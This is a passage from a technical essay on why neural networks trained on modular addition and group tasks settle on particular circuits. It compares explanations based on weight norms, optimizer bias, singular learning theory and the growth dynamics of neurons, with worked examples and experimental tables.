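The prediction about single frequencies is well supported, but most trained networks do not use every frequency. Yip and colleagues usually found three to five main frequencies. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 and could recover 95% of the test accuracy with, on average, the strongest 6.7 of the 15 frequencies. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed used two of the six nontrivial irreps, and repeated runs on S5 favor an irrep that is not the most efficient.

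The choice of norm could explain part of the gap. The squared L2 norm of one of these squaring neurons grows with the square of its size, while its output grows with the cube. Two neurons that each supply half the output therefore have a combined squared norm 1.26 times that of one neuron that supplies all of it. This favors a few strong frequencies over many weak ones.

The table compares three circuits for addition modulo 31, built from squaring neurons. All frequencies in a circuit have equal strength and use the same number of neurons. The normalized margins leave out a constant factor, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

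| Frequencies used | Margin | Normalized by L2,3 | Normalized by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 | 3.46 | 0.69 | **0.31** |
| All 15 | 15.50 | **1.03** | 0.27 |

The circuit with all 15 frequencies wins under the L2,3 norm, and the circuit with five wins under the L2 norm. The task and the network design are the same in both columns.

The same arithmetic fits a pattern that McCracken and colleagues could not explain. Their perceptrons with one hidden layer learned all the frequencies, but those with trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer learned only a handful. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a neuron's output and the squared L2 norm of its weights both grow with the square of the weights' size, so many weak frequencies need no more total squared norm than a few strong ones. With an additional layer, the output grows with the cube,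 so a few strong frequencies need less. The match is suggestive, but the calculation compares finished circuits and does not show whether training can reach them.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compare the efficiency of competing memorizing and generalizing circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each training example, so as the dataset grows it needs larger weights to produce the same scores, whereas a general rule doesn't because it already covers the new examples.

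Suppose, with invented numbers, that to reach a certain margin a memorizing circuit needs 2 units of squared weight per training example, while a general circuit needs 3,000 units in total. With 500 examples, the memorizing circuit needs 1,000 units, less than the general one. With 5,000 examples, it needs 10,000 units, more than three times as much as the general one. The two need the same amount at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size.

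Above this size, a network that has memorized its examples can lower its total loss by moving weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that developed equally fast, test performance improved at once, and when they made the general circuit less efficient, it never took over.

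Near the critical size, the outcome depends on how the squared weight norm grows with a circuit's strength. In the simulation, strengthening a circuit by a factor w multiplies its weight norm by w^(1/κ), where κ plays the role of the number of layers, so the squared norm grows as w^(2/κ). If κ is greater than 2, the squared norm grows more slowly than strength, and one circuit takes over completely. If κ is less than 2, it grows faster than strength, and a mixture of circuits has the smallest squared norm.

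They tested the account on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which no general rule can fit. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the angle-adding method did not.

The account also predicted an effect that no one had reported. If a network has already grokked and training continues on a dataset below the critical size, memorizing the data requires a smaller weight norm than the general rule does, so the network should lose the rule. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell sharply once the dataset was small enough, and the size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. This is expected if weight decay acts on both circuits alike and only their relative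 norms matter.

They also looked for networks that got stuck with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and many others stayed near that level for millions of training epochs (passes through the data) before generalizing fully. Such mixtures were consistent with the account but did not have to occur under it, so they are weaker evidence for it than ungrokking.

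Efficiency also varied considerably from seed to seed. Varma and colleagues suggested that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. This is plausible even for a prime modulus, where all single frequencies are equally good. Modulo 31, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 at equal strength give a margin of 0.28, while frequencies 1, 5 and 6 give 1.14. If training favored more efficient sets, some combinations of frequencies would occur more often than others, even if each frequency occurred equally often across seeds.

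### Is a smaller weight norm the cause?

Recent experiments confirm that weight decay has a strong effect on grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay strengths on addition modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | None | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
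| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | None | – |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the squared weight norm fell from 13,419 after memorization to 1,942 after generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found such a drop in all 14 runs that had a real delay between memorization and generalization. The median norm at generalization was 42% of the norm at memorization, and runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner.

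However, a falling weight norm could be either a cause or a consequence of finding the general rule, since a network that has found the rule can shrink its weights without losing accuracy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this objection and proposes that weight decay helps the network learn new features by making each update larger relative to the weights it changes. In its experiments, changing the learning rate affected grokking more than changing the weight decay did. Weight decay could therefore speed up grokking without selecting the lowest-norm circuit.

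Networks can also grok without weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without decay, compared with 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which networks grokked modular addition without decay while their weight norm increased. These results rule out the claim that generalization always requires a shrinking L2 norm. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking without decay made their explanation incomplete, and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

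Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argued in *When Data Falls Short* that their experiments refute the weight-decay explanation. They trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on addition modulo 107 with only 20% of the possible pairs. The second network generalized without weight decay while its norm rose, whereas networks trained on the same pairs without the first network's outputs failed to generalize even after 30,000 epochs. But the first network had already learned a general rule, so the experiment is weak evidence about which circuit training would have found from the examples alone. In a comparison with 30% of the pairs and no outputs from another network, networks grokked within 15,000 epochs with weight decay but not without it.

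The more serious difficulty is that training can favor circuits that minimize something other than the L2 norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the L1 norm or the nuclear norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it favors solutions in which many weights are zero. Penalizing the nuclear norm favors weight matrices with simple, repetitive structure. Both penalties produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and with the L1 penalty the L2 norm rose even as the network generalized. Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of whichever penalty favors the general solution. These results are still compatible with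 a preference for circuits that keep some measure of the weights small.

### Different optimizers favor different norms

Even without an explicit penalty, the training procedure can favor solutions that are small by a particular measure. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the most common optimizer in grokking experiments, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it isn't much larger in some directions than in others.

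Each of these rules lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size, but the measure of size differs. For plain gradient descent, it is the L2 length. For moving every weight by the same amount, it is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one weight. For Muon, it is the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that this difference carries over to the final solution. Gradient descent tends toward a large margin relative to the L2 norm, Adam relative to the L∞ norm, and Muon relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer.

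The ranking of two solutions can change with the norm. Suppose two solutions produce the same margin, one with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with weights (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Gradient descent's bias toward a small L2 norm would favor the first, whose L2 norm is 1 compared with 1.2 for the second. Adam's bias toward a small L∞ norm would favor the second, whose L∞ norm is 0.6 compared with 1 for the first.

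The theorem covers tasks with two possible answers and networks with smooth activation functions, unlike ReLU. It also assumes that the relative sizes of the weights converge, and it guarantees only that training ends at a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum, which may not be the best solution overall. Gronich and Vardi trained small networks to sort 2,048 handwritten digits into even and odd. Each type of optimizer achieved the largest margin by its own measure, and ReLU networks behaved the same way.

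Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by the L2 norm but trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The most efficient circuit by their measure need not be the most efficient under AdamW. Their tests worked anyway, perhaps because memorizing a large dataset is inefficient by almost any measure. Two general circuits may be much closer in efficiency, so the choice of norm matters more when comparing them.

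Optimizers also change solutions in ways that may not show up in accuracy. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, on financial time series, different optimizers produced different functions with statistically indistinguishable test errors. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam on data with misleading shortcuts learned a richer set of features, while those trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes gradients on small batches of examples, relied more on simple ones. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while Muon learns them all at the same rate and can fail to learn structure that generalizes. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu et al., 2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of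 solution they produce as well as for their speed.

### When two circuits cost almost the same

The experiments in which Sager and colleagues spread a circuit from about 154 to about 254 of 256 neurons are a direct test of whether weight size determines the circuit. Before each Adam update, they rescaled the gradient g_j of each neuron's incoming weights to

(g_j / ‖g_j‖) × ((1 − β)‖g_j‖ + βḡ),

where ‖g_j‖ is the size of the gradient and ḡ is the average size over the layer. Setting β = 0 leaves the gradients alone and gives the standard network. Setting β = 1 makes them equally large without changing their directions and gives the equalized network.

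Both networks still added angles. A formula made of the cosines cos(w(a+b−c)), fitted to either network's scores on the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly. However, these cosines explained only 57% of the variance in the standard network's scores and 42% in the equalized network's. The equalized network also spread its computation over more frequencies.

The two circuits were almost equally efficient. The average margin was 5.02 in the standard network and 5.15 in the equalized one, and the weight norms were 26.10 and 26.65. Dividing the margin by the cube of the norm, the natural comparison for networks with three layers of weights, makes the concentrated circuit only about 4% more efficient. The distributed circuit stayed distributed when training continued under the equalized rule for 200,000 epochs. When Sager and colleagues switched a standard network to equalized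 gradients after it had grokked, its circuit spread out within a few hundred epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 0.98. Total weight size therefore cannot explain which of these two circuits a network has.

The norms associated with different optimizers do not explain it either. Adam and Muon favor different norms, yet both produced concentrated circuits:

| Optimizer | Weights that it rescales together | Test accuracy | Effective share of neurons |
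|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Each weight separately | 0.998 | 60% |
| RMSProp | Each weight separately | 0.992 | 47% |
| Lion | Each weight separately | 0.985 | 54% |
| Adafactor | Each weight, approximately | 0.991 | 52% |
| LAMB | Each weight, then each layer | 0.995 | 54% |
| LARS | Each layer | 0.967 | 61% |
| Muon | Each weight matrix | 0.999 | 52% |
| Shampoo | Each weight matrix | 0.986 | 56% |
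| Nero | Each neuron | 0.985 | 99% |
| Adam with equalized gradients | Each neuron, before Adam | 0.976 | 99% |

Nero ran without weight decay and keeps the size of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, so it is not a clean comparison. Sager and colleagues therefore also varied how many neurons shared one rescaling factor within Adam. With groups of eight or more, the circuit stayed as concentrated as before. The effective share rose to 70% for groups of four, 75% for pairs and 99% for single neurons.

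They traced the effect to a competition between the gradient and weight decay within each neuron. In their standard set-up, weight decay adds λw_j to the gradient g_j before Adam rescales the sum, so Adam takes a roughly full-sized step however small the sum is. If a neuron's gradient is weak compared with its decay term, most of that step shrinks its weights, and the neuron fades even if the decay itself is tiny. Neurons whose gradients are large relative to the decay stay in use.

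To test this, Sager and colleagues changed the gradient and the decay separately:

| Gradient | Weight decay | Effective share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 61% |
| Equalized | Unchanged | 99% |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratios as equalizing | 99% |
| Equalized | Rescaled to keep the original ratios | 57% |

The outcome depended on the ratio of gradient to decay in each neuron, whether the experimenters changed the gradient or the decay. Weight decay thus shapes the circuit here by removing neurons whose gradients are too weak to maintain them, not by finding the circuit with the least total weight.

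This explanation also accounts for much of the behavior in other set-ups. With AdamW, which keeps weight decay out of the rescaling step, circuits were already spread over 91% of the neurons, and equalizing the gradients raised this to 96%. In a standard transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the share was about 96% with or without equalizing. A language model with 30 million weights, trained on short stories with Adam and the original form of decay, left 24% of its neurons nearly unused. Balancing the decay against each neuron's gradient reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's predictions. The explanation is less complete for a wide transformer in which a small constant in Adam's formula, rather than weight decay, competed with the gradient. Keeping the original ratios removed only about half of the effect.

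The two circuits use about the same resources but respond differently to losing neurons. Sager and colleagues deleted neurons from the modular-addition networks, each time choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated circuit and 61 in the distributed one. But when they deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the concentrated circuit could lose 62% of its neurons and still keep at least 90% accuracy, while the distributed circuit could lose only 20% of its neurons.

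When retrained on subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition, the network with the concentrated circuit reached 90% accuracy after 640 epochs. The network with the distributed circuit took 1,540, and a new network took 1,410. Most of the concentrated network's advantage came from neurons it had barely used. In a separate set of runs, removing those neurons before retraining increased its time from 652 to 1,204 epochs, compared with 1,480 for the distributed network. On multiplication, both retrained networks were slower than a new one, taking at least 1,800 epochs instead of 1,200.

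## The view that training prefers the circuit with the most weight settings

A weight norm describes one setting of the weights, but many settings can implement the same circuit. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Swapping two neurons, or changing the incoming weights of a neuron that has no outgoing weights, also leaves it unchanged. Some circuits can be implemented by more settings than others. If training were a random search among the weight settings that fit the data, it would usually end on the circuit with the most settings, even if another circuit had a smaller norm or a larger margin.

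A model with three weights shows how a random choice of weights can favor one function over another. Let f(x) = ux + vwx², where each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and let the only training example be f(1) = 1. Seven of the 27 settings fit it. Five of them have u = 1 and vw = 0, which gives f(x) = x. The other two have u = 0 and vw = 1, which gives f(x) = x². A random choice among the seven therefore gives f(x) = x with probability 5/7. The two functions differ at x = 2, where their outputs are 2 and 4. Since both fit the training example equally well, the preference for f(x) = x comes entirely from the larger number of weight settings that produce it.

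### Random weights and simple functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call this translation the parameter-function map. They write P(f) for the probability that randomly drawn weights implement the function f. For a function that fits the training set S, Bayes' rule then gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. In the three-weight model, P(f) is 5/27 for x and 2/27 for x², and P(S) is 7/27. Training data rules functions out but leaves the ratios among the survivors as they were.

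In real networks P(f) varies enormously, and simple functions get most of the total. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) found that on binary inputs P(f) stays below roughly 2^(−aK(f)), where K(f) is the complexity of the function, ideally the length of the shortest program that computes it. When a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves this limit. The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancel and simple functions keep a substantial share of the total. Changing the spread of the initial weights can push a below 1. At a = 0.5, ten more bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 32 but multiply the number of functions by 1,024. Complex functions then take most of the total, and the network generalizes poorly.

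Mingard also studied a simplified network with discrete weights, in which every network corresponds to a logical formula. Functions with short formulas need only a small weight norm, and random weights are exponentially more likely to implement them than functions with long formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias. In this model, the solution with the smallest weight norm also tends to have the most weight settings, so observing that training finds it would not show which explanation was right.

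However, P(f) ranks functions, not circuits. On S5, all circuits that generalize perfectly give the same 14,400 answers, so they all count as one function. A preference for simple functions could explain why a network generalizes instead of memorizing, but not why it uses one irrep instead of another. Explaining which irrep it uses requires counting the weight settings of each circuit separately.

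### Gradient descent as a random sampler

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so the argument also needs evidence that it behaves as if it did. Early work looked for conditions under which it would. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes training with a constant step size, in which the weights move toward an optimum and then bounce around it. With the right settings, the bouncing approximates a random draw from the Bayesian distribution near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes the match conditional on the noise from small batches being equally strong in every direction and at every point. Gradient noise in neural networks generally does not meet this condition.

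Mingard and colleagues tested the claim by counting how often training produced each function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, using 10,000 training images. They stopped each run once the network classified all of these correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. Each pattern of labels counted as one function, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. After a million runs, they compared the frequency of each pattern with its Bayesian probability, which they estimated with a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network with random weights.

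The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability in both, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% after gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimizers, with networks designed for images and with a network that classified movie reviews. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias, and that the choice of optimizer, batch size and learning rate has a smaller effect.

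A factor of ten is tiny compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, but it can turn even odds between two good circuits into ten to one. The evidence therefore supports the sampler as an explanation of why networks avoid absurd solutions, but it is too coarse to predict which of two good circuits training will find.

In his later work, Mingard finds that optimizers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. A network learns features when training reshapes its internal representations instead of only recombining the random ones it started with. The circuits for group tasks are learned features, since training tunes each neuron to one frequency or irrep.

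The gradient rescaling of Sager and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It changed neither the network nor the data, so every circuit kept the same number of weight settings, yet the circuit spread out. At this level of detail, the training rule has more than a second-order influence.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to count the weight settings around a solution. The measure is the volume of the region around a minimum of the loss where the loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small amount ε. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the region extends about √ε in each direction. With d weights, its volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2) as ε falls.

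Neural networks often have minima where the loss rises more slowly in some directions, or not at all. The region then shrinks more slowly than the number of weights would suggest. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It equals d/2 for a bowl-shaped minimum and is smaller for a flatter (singular) one, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. The table gives four small cases, with the unused weight kept between −1 and 1.

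| Loss near the minimum | Weights | Size of region at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| u², with v unused | 2 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |

Spare neurons are a common source of flat directions. Suppose three neurons are enough for a task and the network has four. Two of the four can have the same incoming weights and split one neuron's outgoing weight between them in any proportion without changing the function. A circuit that needs fewer neurons leaves more of them spare, so it tends to have more flat directions and a lower λ.

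In a 128-neuron network trained on S5, a circuit for the standard irrep needs at least 25 neurons and could leave 103 spare, while one for standard-times-sign needs at least 100 and could leave only 28. This difference would fit the standard irrep's higher frequency across seeds. But trained networks do not necessarily leave their extra neurons idle. The one Chughtai and colleagues analyzed used nearly all of them for the standard irrep, so a circuit's minimum size is a poor substitute for measuring λ.

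### Free energy and a worked example

The Bayesian calculation discounts each weight setting by e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of training examples and the loss is an average per example. Around a minimum with loss L, settings whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n hardly count. The rest form a region of volume about c(1/n)^λ, each discounted by roughly e^(−nL). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

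F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. The constant c, which reflects the region's overall size, drops out because it doesn't grow with n. A region 1,000 times larger than another, but with a λ that is higher by 3, loses its advantage by n = 10. The theory therefore favors the circuit with the most settings at a precision of about 1/n, which may not be the circuit with the largest region overall.

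Suppose circuit A has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, while circuit B is more accurate but less flat, with a loss of 0.01 and λ = 60.

| Examples n | F of circuit A | F of circuit B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 424 | A |
| 10,000 | 292 | 653 | A |
| 54,500 | 1,199 | 1,199 | About even |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,691 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 50 log n, or n / log n = 5,000, which gives n ≈ 54,500. A's flatness outweighs its higher loss until n reaches that number, after which B is favored. Because free energy is a logarithm, the odds change abruptly, and another 1,000 examples move them from about even to more than 6,000 to 1 in favor of B.

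When two circuits fit equally well, the nL terms cancel and the odds favor the circuit with the lower λ by n^Δλ to 1, where Δλ is the difference in λ. With the 5,760 training pairs that Jeong and colleagues used on S5, a difference of 1 would give odds of 5,760 to 1. A Bayesian sampler would then produce the same circuit almost every time, as in their 20 runs. It would rarely produce the varied sets of irreps that Chughtai and colleagues found across seeds, unless those sets had almost identical values of λ. For addition modulo a prime, symmetry gives all single frequencies the same λ, so a sampler would also produce the even spread seen across seeds.

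### Does λ measure simplicity?

A flat minimum need not correspond to a simple function. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize, because its theorems apply equally to models that generalize badly. Skalse gives the example of a polynomial of degree four whose coefficients are products of one to five weights. He argues that, given a single training point at (1, 1), this model would favor a complicated polynomial over a simple one because the complicated one has the lower λ.

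That example doesn't quite work. If each polynomial in turn is the target, each of its five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether its correct value is zero or not, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2. But it is easy to build a model that makes the point. Take a single weight w and let

f(x) = (1 − w³)x⁴ + w³x.

At w = 0 the function is x⁴, and at w = 1 it is x. Both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Keeping w³ within 0.001 of its value at each of these settings allows w a range of 0.2 around 0 but only about 0.00067 around 1. A random search would therefore land this close to x⁴ about 300 times as often as to x. Replacing w³ with w would remove the preference without changing which functions the model can represent.

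In the discussion of Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, accepted the general point but replied that λ measures how much more precision the weights need to refine a nearly correct solution within a given network. V(ε) shrinks by a factor of 2^λ whenever ε halves, so each halving of the remaining error takes about λ more bits of precision. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all, but not why neural networks actually do.

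Patrick Foré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map, because λ is computed from that map. Both can be right, since the general theorems do not establish the value of λ for a particular circuit, or whether it is lower for simple ones. In the same discussion, Skalse and Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, both expected low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, but this has to be checked empirically for each circuit.

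Although Skalse criticizes the theory, Skalse considers gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference is not a serious objection to it. Murfet thinks the gap is larger. Another participant pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize even when they could generalize, and took this as a sign that training and sampling differ. Skalse answered that a sampler would also memorize occasionally. Comparing the observed frequency of memorization with its Bayesian probability would settle this.

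Another objection is that the formula becomes exact as n grows while the number of weights stays fixed, but real networks have very many weights. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that guaranteeing the formula's accuracy could take a number of examples exponential in the number of weights. One of his examples is a network trained on modular addition with squared error. A calculation from statistical physics matches experiments in which each neuron's weights behave like an independent random draw from a fixed distribution, and the network answers correctly because the neurons' errors average out. The free energy then comes mostly from the number of ways to choose the neurons' weights, rather than from the shape of one flat minimum.

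This problem affects the formula F ≈ nL + λ log n, but not the broader idea that the number of weight settings matters. Vaintrob also regards estimates of λ as useful measurements even where the formula fails, and cites his own work, in which such an estimate distinguished memorizing from generalizing networks on modular addition.

### One solution replaces another

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measured both sides of the trade-off in a case where one solution replaced another. They trained transformers on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the eight numbers in x, plus noise. The eight coefficients of that sum defined the task and stayed the same within a sequence. The network had to predict each y from the pairs before it. This is in-context learning, because the network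 works out the task from its input without changing its weights.

Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks from a fixed list of M tasks. A network could treat each sequence as a new problem and estimate its coefficients by ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the coefficients small. Or it could memorize the list and average the stored tasks, giving the most influence to those that fit the examples best. In a simpler version, each task is a slope and the list contains only 1 and 3. Given enough examples with a slope of 2.5, ridge regression would settle near 2.5, while memorizing would settle on 3. Memorizing is always more accurate on tasks from the list, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows.

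To estimate λ, they sampled weight settings near those of a trained network and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a flat region and a low λ. The results broadly followed the formula:

| Tasks in the list | Loss of memorizing compared with ridge | λ of memorizing compared with ridge | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Much lower | Lower | Straight to memorizing |
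| 16 to 128 | Lower | Higher for most | Toward ridge, then to memorizing |
| 362 or more | Slightly lower | No memorizing network to measure | To ridge, where it stayed |

In the middle group, the loss on new tasks first fell toward the level of ridge regression and then rose again. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. Having more training tasks thus kept the simpler solution in place for longer, as we would expect from the formula if more tasks shrink the loss gap and widen the gap in λ.

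The measurements have gaps, though. Carroll and colleagues measured λ mainly at the end of training, so their value for ridge regression comes from networks with long lists rather than from the networks that passed through ridge regression before memorizing. When they tracked λ during training, it spiked near the switch for some of the shorter lists in the middle group, but not clearly for the longer ones. The λ of the memorizing networks also stopped rising once lists had more than 32 tasks, possibly because those networks had only partly learned the memorizing method.

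All the networks started from the same initial weights, so the experiment shows how the data changes the outcome but not how often each outcome would occur across seeds. It also used no weight decay, unlike most experiments on group tasks. Weight decay pulls the weights of idle neurons toward zero, which removes some of the freedom that λ is supposed to measure.

### Sample count and training time

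The free-energy formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, and has no variable for training steps. To apply it to training, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *You Are What You Eat* that gradient descent changes its preferences over the course of training as a Bayesian learner would with more data. They acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights.

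The hypothesis fails for long task lists even in the regression experiment, where it is natural because every step used 1,024 new sequences and the network saw more than 150 million in all. Memorizing always has the lower loss, so a Bayesian learner should eventually switch to it however long the list is. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered whether the networks were too small, had trained for too few steps or had lost the ability to change, but reached no firm conclusion.

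Grokking is harder to explain this way. A network on a group task sees the same examples repeatedly, so n stays fixed while one circuit replaces another. Grokking also reverses the direction of the regression experiment, where training moved from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one. In grokking, training moves from memorized answers to a general rule that fits the training examples about equally well and is presumably simpler. If the general rule has the lower λ and no higher loss, the leading terms of the formula favor it from the start, so memorization should not come first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the smaller terms they left out could account for such a transition. Alternatively, memorization may come first because gradient descent can build it faster.

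## The view that the fastest-growing circuit wins

Gradient descent builds circuits gradually, and several can grow in the same network at once. If one fits the training data while the others are still small, the network may keep it, even if another circuit would have needed less weight or could be implemented by more settings of the weights. Growth rates early in training would then determine which circuit the network ends up with.

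Small differences in growth rate can have large effects because growth compounds. A neuron affects the output through the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other. The neuron grows slowly when both are tiny, then faster as growth in either one strengthens the gradient for the other.

How much this helps the leader depends on how many weights multiply together. In a ReLU neuron, an incoming weight multiplies an outgoing one, and the neuron's size r grows at a rate proportional to r. In a neuron that squares its input, the incoming weight appears twice in the product, and the size grows at a rate proportional to r². The table gives a rival's size when a leader that started at size 0.01 reaches size 1. "Pull" is how strongly the training error drives a neuron of a given size.

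| Rival neuron | Two factors (ReLU) | Three factors (squaring) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 10% smaller, same pull | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| Starts at the same size, half the pull | 0.10 | 0.020 |

With two factors, a rival that starts 10% smaller stays 10% smaller. With three, it ends up twelve times smaller than the leader.

The fastest-growing circuit also changes the error that trains the slower ones, though how much depends on the loss. Most of the experiments on group tasks use cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among several answers. Its gradient shrinks on every example that the network already answers correctly and confidently. Once one circuit can produce such answers, slower circuits receive little gradient, and weight decay may remove them. Squared error requires the network to match a target number for every possible answer, so a slower circuit keeps growing if it supplies a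 missing part of the target.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this picture into a step-by-step approximation of training. It applies to two-layer networks with tiny initial weights, whose loss typically stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. At any moment, some neurons are active and shape the output, while the others are dormant, with weights so close to zero that they barely affect it. Training alternates between two steps:

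1. Each dormant neuron turns its weights toward the remaining error, which is the target minus the output of the active neurons. Its utility U is the average, over all inputs, of its own output multiplied by this error. The dormant neurons hardly change the error, so they do not affect one another.
2. The first dormant neuron whose weight norm reaches 1 becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they reach a minimum of the loss, which drops sharply. This leaves a new remaining error, and so new utilities, for the neurons that are still dormant.

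During the first step, a neuron with weight norm r grows according to

dr/dt = κ r^(κ−1) U,

where κ is the number of factors, two for a ReLU neuron and three for a squaring neuron. The "pull" in the table above is this utility. A neuron can therefore become active early by starting large, by starting in a good direction or by turning toward a direction with high utility. It can also lose its place later, since minimizing the loss sometimes brings an active neuron's weights back near zero.

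For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues worked out which frequency a network learns first. They represented each number modulo 20 by a list of 20 values, built from waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A frequency's highest utility grows with the cube of its strength, so the three utilities are in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1. A network of 18 squaring neurons learned the frequencies in that order. By their formula, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to zero. A simulation of the alternating steps closely followed ordinary gradient descent from the same initial weights.

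The same analysis covers attention heads in a simplified transformer without softmax (the step that turns attention scores into proportions). On in-context linear regression, the heads first learn the directions in which the inputs vary most. A direction with twice the variance has four times the utility.

The approximation has a full proof only for a very simple linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. For that model, Kunin and colleagues proved that the alternating steps match gradient descent with infinitely small steps as the initial weights shrink to zero. For other models, the evidence for the match comes from simulations. In their analysis of modular addition, Kunin and colleagues also assume that all the neurons for one frequency become active together.

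### Which irrep a network learns first

Marchetti and colleagues extended the analysis from frequencies to irreps, and from two inputs to sequences of k group elements that the network must combine. At every stage, the next irrep is the one with the highest score among those the network has not yet learned:

score(ρ) = ‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2).

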